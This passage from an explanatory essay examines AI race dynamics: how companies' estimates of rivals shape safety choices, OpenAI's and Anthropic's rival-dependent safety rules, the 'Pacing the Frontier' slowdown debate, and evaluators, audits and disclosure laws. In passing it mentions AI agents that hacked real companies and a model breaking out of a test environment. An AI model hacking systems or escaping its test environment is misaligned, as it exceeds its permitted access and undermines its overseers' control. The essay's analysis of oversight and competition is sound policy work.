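chance of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. This gave players a strong reason to be slightly less safe than their rival. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum, a player who chose Unsafe once would win outright against a rival who never did, with a 10% risk of a setback. The prize would then average 90 points, compared with 50 for a tie.

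Players chose Unsafe in 64% of decisions in the 10% group and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that a 90% maximum would produce more caution than 60%, but it did not. They had also predicted that people's general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate gambling task, would affect their choices, but it did not.

The strongest pattern was that players copied their rivals. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model, if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round.

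The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less certain. If both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) in one version of the analysis and not significant (p = 0.11) in another. Players who had just chosen Unsafe, however, were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. In a simpler analysis that didn't separate these cases, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often overall. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so another experiment is needed to confirm them.

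The experiment also did not test misjudgement, because players could see their rival's exact position, previous choice and accumulated risk. People who copy a rival's actions would probably also copy actions they wrongly believe it has taken, but showing this would require a version in which some players receive false or imprecise information.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had leading language models play the same game. The models' strategies were more extreme than people's and varied less from player to player. Simulations with AI players are therefore a poor substitute for experiments with people, though the people who played had never run a company either.

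### How far this applies to real companies

All the models assume that safety work slows development. A test that delays a release does, but some safety work also makes a product better or easier to sell. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Stafford and colleagues in which safety work and research progress are partly complementary. If that is closer to the truth, a frightened company has less to gain by cutting safety than the formula *D*/*e* implies.

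Armstrong and colleagues' model also assumes a single prize, which goes to whoever is first. In practice, AI companies that come second or third still earn billions. A company that expects to sell its next model even if it isn't first has less reason to cut corners when a rival looks close. The single-prize assumption would fit better if AI began to improve itself very quickly.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) starts from the familiar idea that competition tends to weaken safety, and calculates how strong the incentives to race would be in a period of very fast AI progress. The calculation needs assumed values for the danger and the prize. No one has measured either, and a company's guesses about them could be further off than its estimates of its rivals.

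There is little documentation of what companies did after misjudging a rival. A rumour about Anthropic's chatbot seems to have hurried OpenAI into launching ChatGPT in 2022, but this doesn't show how many safety checks OpenAI gave up. A useful study would need a company's estimate of its rivals when it made a decision, the tests it planned and the tests it ran. It would also have to separate the effect of the estimate from that of commercial pressure, which would have existed anyway.

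### Giving up instead

A company that overestimates a rival may also conclude that it cannot win. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a follower that is behind by at least *e* has no reason to try to overtake, even if the leader takes every precaution. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) analyses when states use a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. When the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state holds back unless it catches up. When they are very hostile, a more capable state that is behind may cut corners to gamble on getting ahead.

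An overestimate of the leader can therefore lead to either restraint or recklessness, depending on how much the follower minds losing. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example of restraint. Argentina and Brazil could have built nuclear weapons, but they knew how far behind they were and accepted help with peaceful nuclear technology instead. North Korea, which was more hostile, built the weapons anyway. By their account, Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force partly hoping the United States would give up, but it competed harder instead.

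The follower's restraint also makes the race safer only if the leader knows about it. In the table of errors above, a follower that wrongly thinks it is too far behind becomes more careful, but the chance of disaster stays at 40% because the leader still believes it has a serious competitor. If the leader knew the follower had given up, it could choose full safety. A company that quits quietly, or pretends to its investors that it is still competing, does not give the leader that chance.

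AI companies that thought they were far behind have mostly looked for more resources, as Musk did for OpenAI in 2018. Microsoft came closer to giving up in 2019, when it backed OpenAI instead of trying to catch up alone, but that left Google with a stronger competitor.

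## Can estimates of rivals be checked, and what depends on them?

OpenAI and Anthropic both include judgements about rivals in their safety rules, so a wrong estimate can change how much caution those rules require, even if nobody at either company wants to cut corners.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what safeguards those abilities require. When OpenAI revised it in April 2025, it added that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit that it was adjusting its requirements, and check that doing so did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.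 OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

OpenAI staff make these judgements. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and advises the company's leaders, and the conditions do not include an outside check. The public admission would let outsiders object, but only after OpenAI had decided. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. If several developers had a similar clause, a single careless release could lead all of them to loosen their rules.

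The clause at least depends on something outsiders can observe, because anyone can try to get around the safeguards on a released system, whereas Anthropic's equivalent depends on what its rivals are about to build.

Anthropic gave up a firm safety promise partly because of a forecast about its rivals. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, promised a pause if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling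 Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, argues that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Narrower promises replaced it, covering only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. One way to cross that threshold is to double the pace of AI progress through automated research.

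| What Anthropic believes about its competitors | Must it delay? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence shows that none will soon have such a model | Yes, until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all those with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Yes, until its own precautions are at least as good |
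| One is close and less careful | No |
| It cannot tell | No |

The policy contains no promise to delay when Anthropic doesn't know how far a rival has got, or when it believes a reckless one is close behind, though Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing even where no promise applies. If Anthropic overestimates a rival, it therefore escapes the duty to delay, and a rival's secrecy can have the same result. Anthropic expects that in many cases it will lack the information to decide and will have to use its "best judgment".

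These promises may already matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic announced, in a filing for its share sale, that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. If Anthropic is about to build a model that does, its duty to delay depends on whether OpenAI or anyone else is close. The two companies share the top of Epoch's capabilities index, so Anthropic is unlikely to have clear evidence that no rival is close.

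Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. If the company wants to go ahead partly because other developers' models pose similar risks anyway, it must set out what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's public mission, must approve the report.

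Anthropic must also bring in an outside reviewer if the report covers a highly capable model and its redactions prevent readers from judging the risk. The reviewer sees nearly everything and publishes comments. It can check whether Anthropic reasons well about OpenAI, but it would need access to OpenAI to find out whether Anthropic is right.

### The calls for pacing

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they wanted the means to slow AI development if it ever became necessary. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026).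 The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

The newsletter The AI Daily Brief reported that critics called the signatories naive about China and accused them of asking Washington to stop work that their companies could stop themselves. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, repeated the second objection in September, according to the Chinese news site Guancha. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the usual reply, that no company can risk slowing down alone. Which side is right depends partly on how close the rivals are. A company could stop for three months and still be ahead if its lead were a year, but not if it were a month.

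Dario Amodei's September essay applied this reasoning to countries. He proposed three steps: evaluators working inside every frontier developer, common limits agreed among companies in democracies, and then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. According to Bauschard's summary of the passage on China, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Amodei had already suggested in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk that a country two years ahead could use six months of its lead to work on safety.

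This rule makes the safe amount of slowing depend directly on an estimate. Let *L* be the American lead, in months of progress at full speed. Suppose that American developers slow to a fraction *v* of that speed while Chinese developers advance at a fraction *u* of it. If *u* is greater than *v*, the lead lasts

*L* / (*u* − *v*) months

Suppose American developers go at half speed and Chinese developers match the old American pace, so that *v* is 0.5 and *u* is 1. A lead of eight months, the US government's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, would last 16 months. A lead of two and a half months, in the middle of Graylin's range, would last five months. A government that planned for 16 months but had only five would lose its lead 11 months earlier than it expected.

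Chinese developers might also slow down. The LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, by tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), argues that the important question is how the gap would change if American companies slowed. Chinese models get some of their ability from China's own chips, researchers and data, and some from the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese developers would have less to distil, and *u* in the formula would fall. If it fell to 0.75, the lead of eight months would last 32 months and the lead of two and a half would last ten. Nobody knows the value of *u*, but it matters as much as the size of the lead, which is what people usually argue about.

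In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026), who writes for the research organisation Forethought, thinks the lead in months is the wrong one to rely on. Parrack puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one. A leading American developer has perhaps 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. Extra compute does not speed up research in proportion, and these two figures fit a rule in which speed grows with the square root of compute. American developers could therefore use less compute for research, still keep pace with China, and use the rest for safety work and for serving customers.

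Parrack also argues that rushing does not always save time. By October, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

This is a good argument, but it replaces a guess about the American lead in months with a guess about compute. Estimates of DeepSeek's compute have differed by a factor of two or more. If the typical Chinese developer had twice the compute that Parrack assumes, the American compute advantage would fall from 3.5 times to 1.75 times, and by the same square-root rule American research would be only 1.3 times as fast. Parrack considers other ways the argument could fail. For example, China might pool its compute when American companies could not. He also calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal models or methods.

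Others thought any slowdown would be a mistake. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Trump, who opposed slowing down because he wanted the United States to stay ahead.

China's government did not welcome the plan either. Amodei had also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry took the essay as evidence of an American drive for "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to slow it down and widen the American lead.

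That objection is serious because the third step cannot work without China. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently second, and that the United States should threaten to throttle China's AI to get it to agree to a mutual deal. Bauschard warns that a very large American lead might tempt Beijing to act against Taiwan or American AI companies before the lead became permanent. A lead that lets the United States slow down safely may therefore make China less willing to join the slowdown.

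On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. Amodei still thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei's answer about China, which is that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. However, Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports that Anthropic had warned in July that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation. Both statements can be true if the lead is large but shrinking.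 Anyone deciding how much to slow down would then need to know how quickly it was shrinking.

Mowshowitz is more critical of Anthropic's own strategy of staying near the front and setting an example that others copy. He thinks this also encourages rivals to race towards AI that surpasses people at everything. Amodei concedes part of the point, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

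Alongside the November essay, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). If it keeps improving its internal models during the pause, rivals that judge it by its public models will underestimate it more each month.

### Where better evidence could come from

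Four sources could replace some of the guessing. They cover different quantities, and most are much weaker for rivals abroad.

| Source | What it shows | Who learns it | What it shows about Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | Ability of internal models, speed, some intentions | The evaluators, and the public in part | Nothing unless they let evaluators in |
| Government testing | Ability | Governments, and the public in part | Ability of released models |
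| State disclosure laws | Intentions, in the form of safety plans, and accidents | State officials and the public | Very little |
| Tracking of data centres | Resources | Anyone | Resources, with large gaps |

Amodei wants evaluators such as METR to have the same continuing access that employees have, both to the training process and to finished models. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei writes that a White House accord on superintelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

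METR's review of a risk report that Anthropic published in August shows what this kind of access can add. In the public version, Anthropic put the acceleration in its progress at "less than a factor of 2". METR read the unredacted version and, according to Zinner, calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. Both statements are accurate, but a rival that read only the public one could have assumed the factor was 1.2 or 1.5. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold of a factor of 2 by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

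Evaluators can thus learn about a developer's speed before it shows in its products, but they can't learn what the developer hasn't noticed. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might identify a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already occurred. Rivals are unlikely to judge Anthropic's speed sooner than Anthropic does.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the evaluators would be independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs that pay around $400,000 a year. Karpf expects that evaluators who earn a fraction of that while working beside its staff would either end up applying for jobs there or be outmatched. Karpf also argues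 that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which could revise them when they got in its way. A law would answer part of this criticism because the company could no longer send evaluators home, which is one reason the November proposal is stronger than the voluntary version.

Government tests have the advantage that developers do not choose them. American and British testers have already corrected flattering impressions of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. They publish many of their results, so other developers can use them too. But they can judge Chinese models only after their release. If Chinese companies stop publishing their models' parameters, testers will also no longer be able to run the models on their own servers.

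American states have taken another approach. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) explains that the laws are meant to protect the public, and mentions AI agents that had hacked real companies. Any information the laws give rivals is a side effect.

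Rivals can learn from a published framework how a company intends to behave, including whether it would relax its rules if they relaxed theirs. An incident report can also give clues about the ability of an unreleased model, for example if the model broke out of a test environment. Neither shows how fast the company is progressing.

The audits will not show whether a company has judged its rivals correctly. Illinois's auditors will check whether a developer follows its own framework, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. A company whose framework lets it lower its safeguards when a rival does could lower them and still pass. A proposed federal law would also have auditors judge whether a company's precautions are adequate, but according to Transformer it would not force the company to follow their advice.

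State laws reach few developers abroad. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it may leave out some Chinese start-ups whose models are close to the leading ones.

Some of the most useful disclosures of 2026 came from rules unrelated to AI safety. Companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors about serious risks, and Anthropic announced in such a filing that it had met its research threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. SpaceX's filing disclosed the number and type of chips at Colossus 2. Competitors can read these filings for free, but private companies do not have to file them.

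Tracking data centres is the only one of the four approaches that works without a rival's cooperation, as the Corona satellites did over the Soviet Union. It is much better for estimating compute than for estimating anything else. Even the number of data centres is uncertain, because sources define them differently. Bauschard notes that available estimates give the United States more than ten times as many as China, but the number of buildings is a poor measure of the chips inside them.

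A pacing agreement with China would need more than this. Guancha reports that Amodei wants strict verification, because China could gain an advantage if the United States held back and China did not. Satellites could reveal a large new site, but not how its owner was using it. Amodei welcomes the hotline that the two governments have set up for reporting AI incidents, but it can carry only what each side chooses to report.

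### The case against openness

The details that best show how fast a developer is moving are often the ones that would help others catch up. Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions, and it has also restricted access internally. Since July, its policy has required it to show fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all regular staff. Evaluators who work inside several companies would be attractive targets for spies, and if Karpf is right about where they will apply for jobs, some would take what they had learned to a competitor. Parrack argues that even now, frontier developers are not on track to protect themselves against a hostile state.

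Accurate knowledge of rivals can also speed up a race. In the models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu and their colleagues, competitors who discover that they are level can take more risks than competitors who are unsure. Anthropic's November filing might have sped up the race by leading a rival to conclude that it had less time than it thought, though there is no evidence yet that any rival reacted this way. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, an agreement can collapse if each company takes too long to see what the others are doing.

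As a compromise, evaluators could confirm that each company was keeping to an agreed limit without publishing how capable its models were. METR came close to this with its spring report on internal models at four companies. From the report, each company could learn that the other three were not hiding a huge advance, but not how they trained their models. The report did not cover Chinese developers.

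If such a report clearly showed that no competitor would soon have a highly capable model, and Anthropic was about to build one, Anthropic's policy would require it to delay until it could make a strong case for safety. The policy would not require a delay if the report showed that OpenAI was as far along as Anthropic and no more careful. A rival that was far behind would therefore gain by proving it, since the delay would give it time to catch up, but companies that depend on investors rarely want to prove that they are behind.
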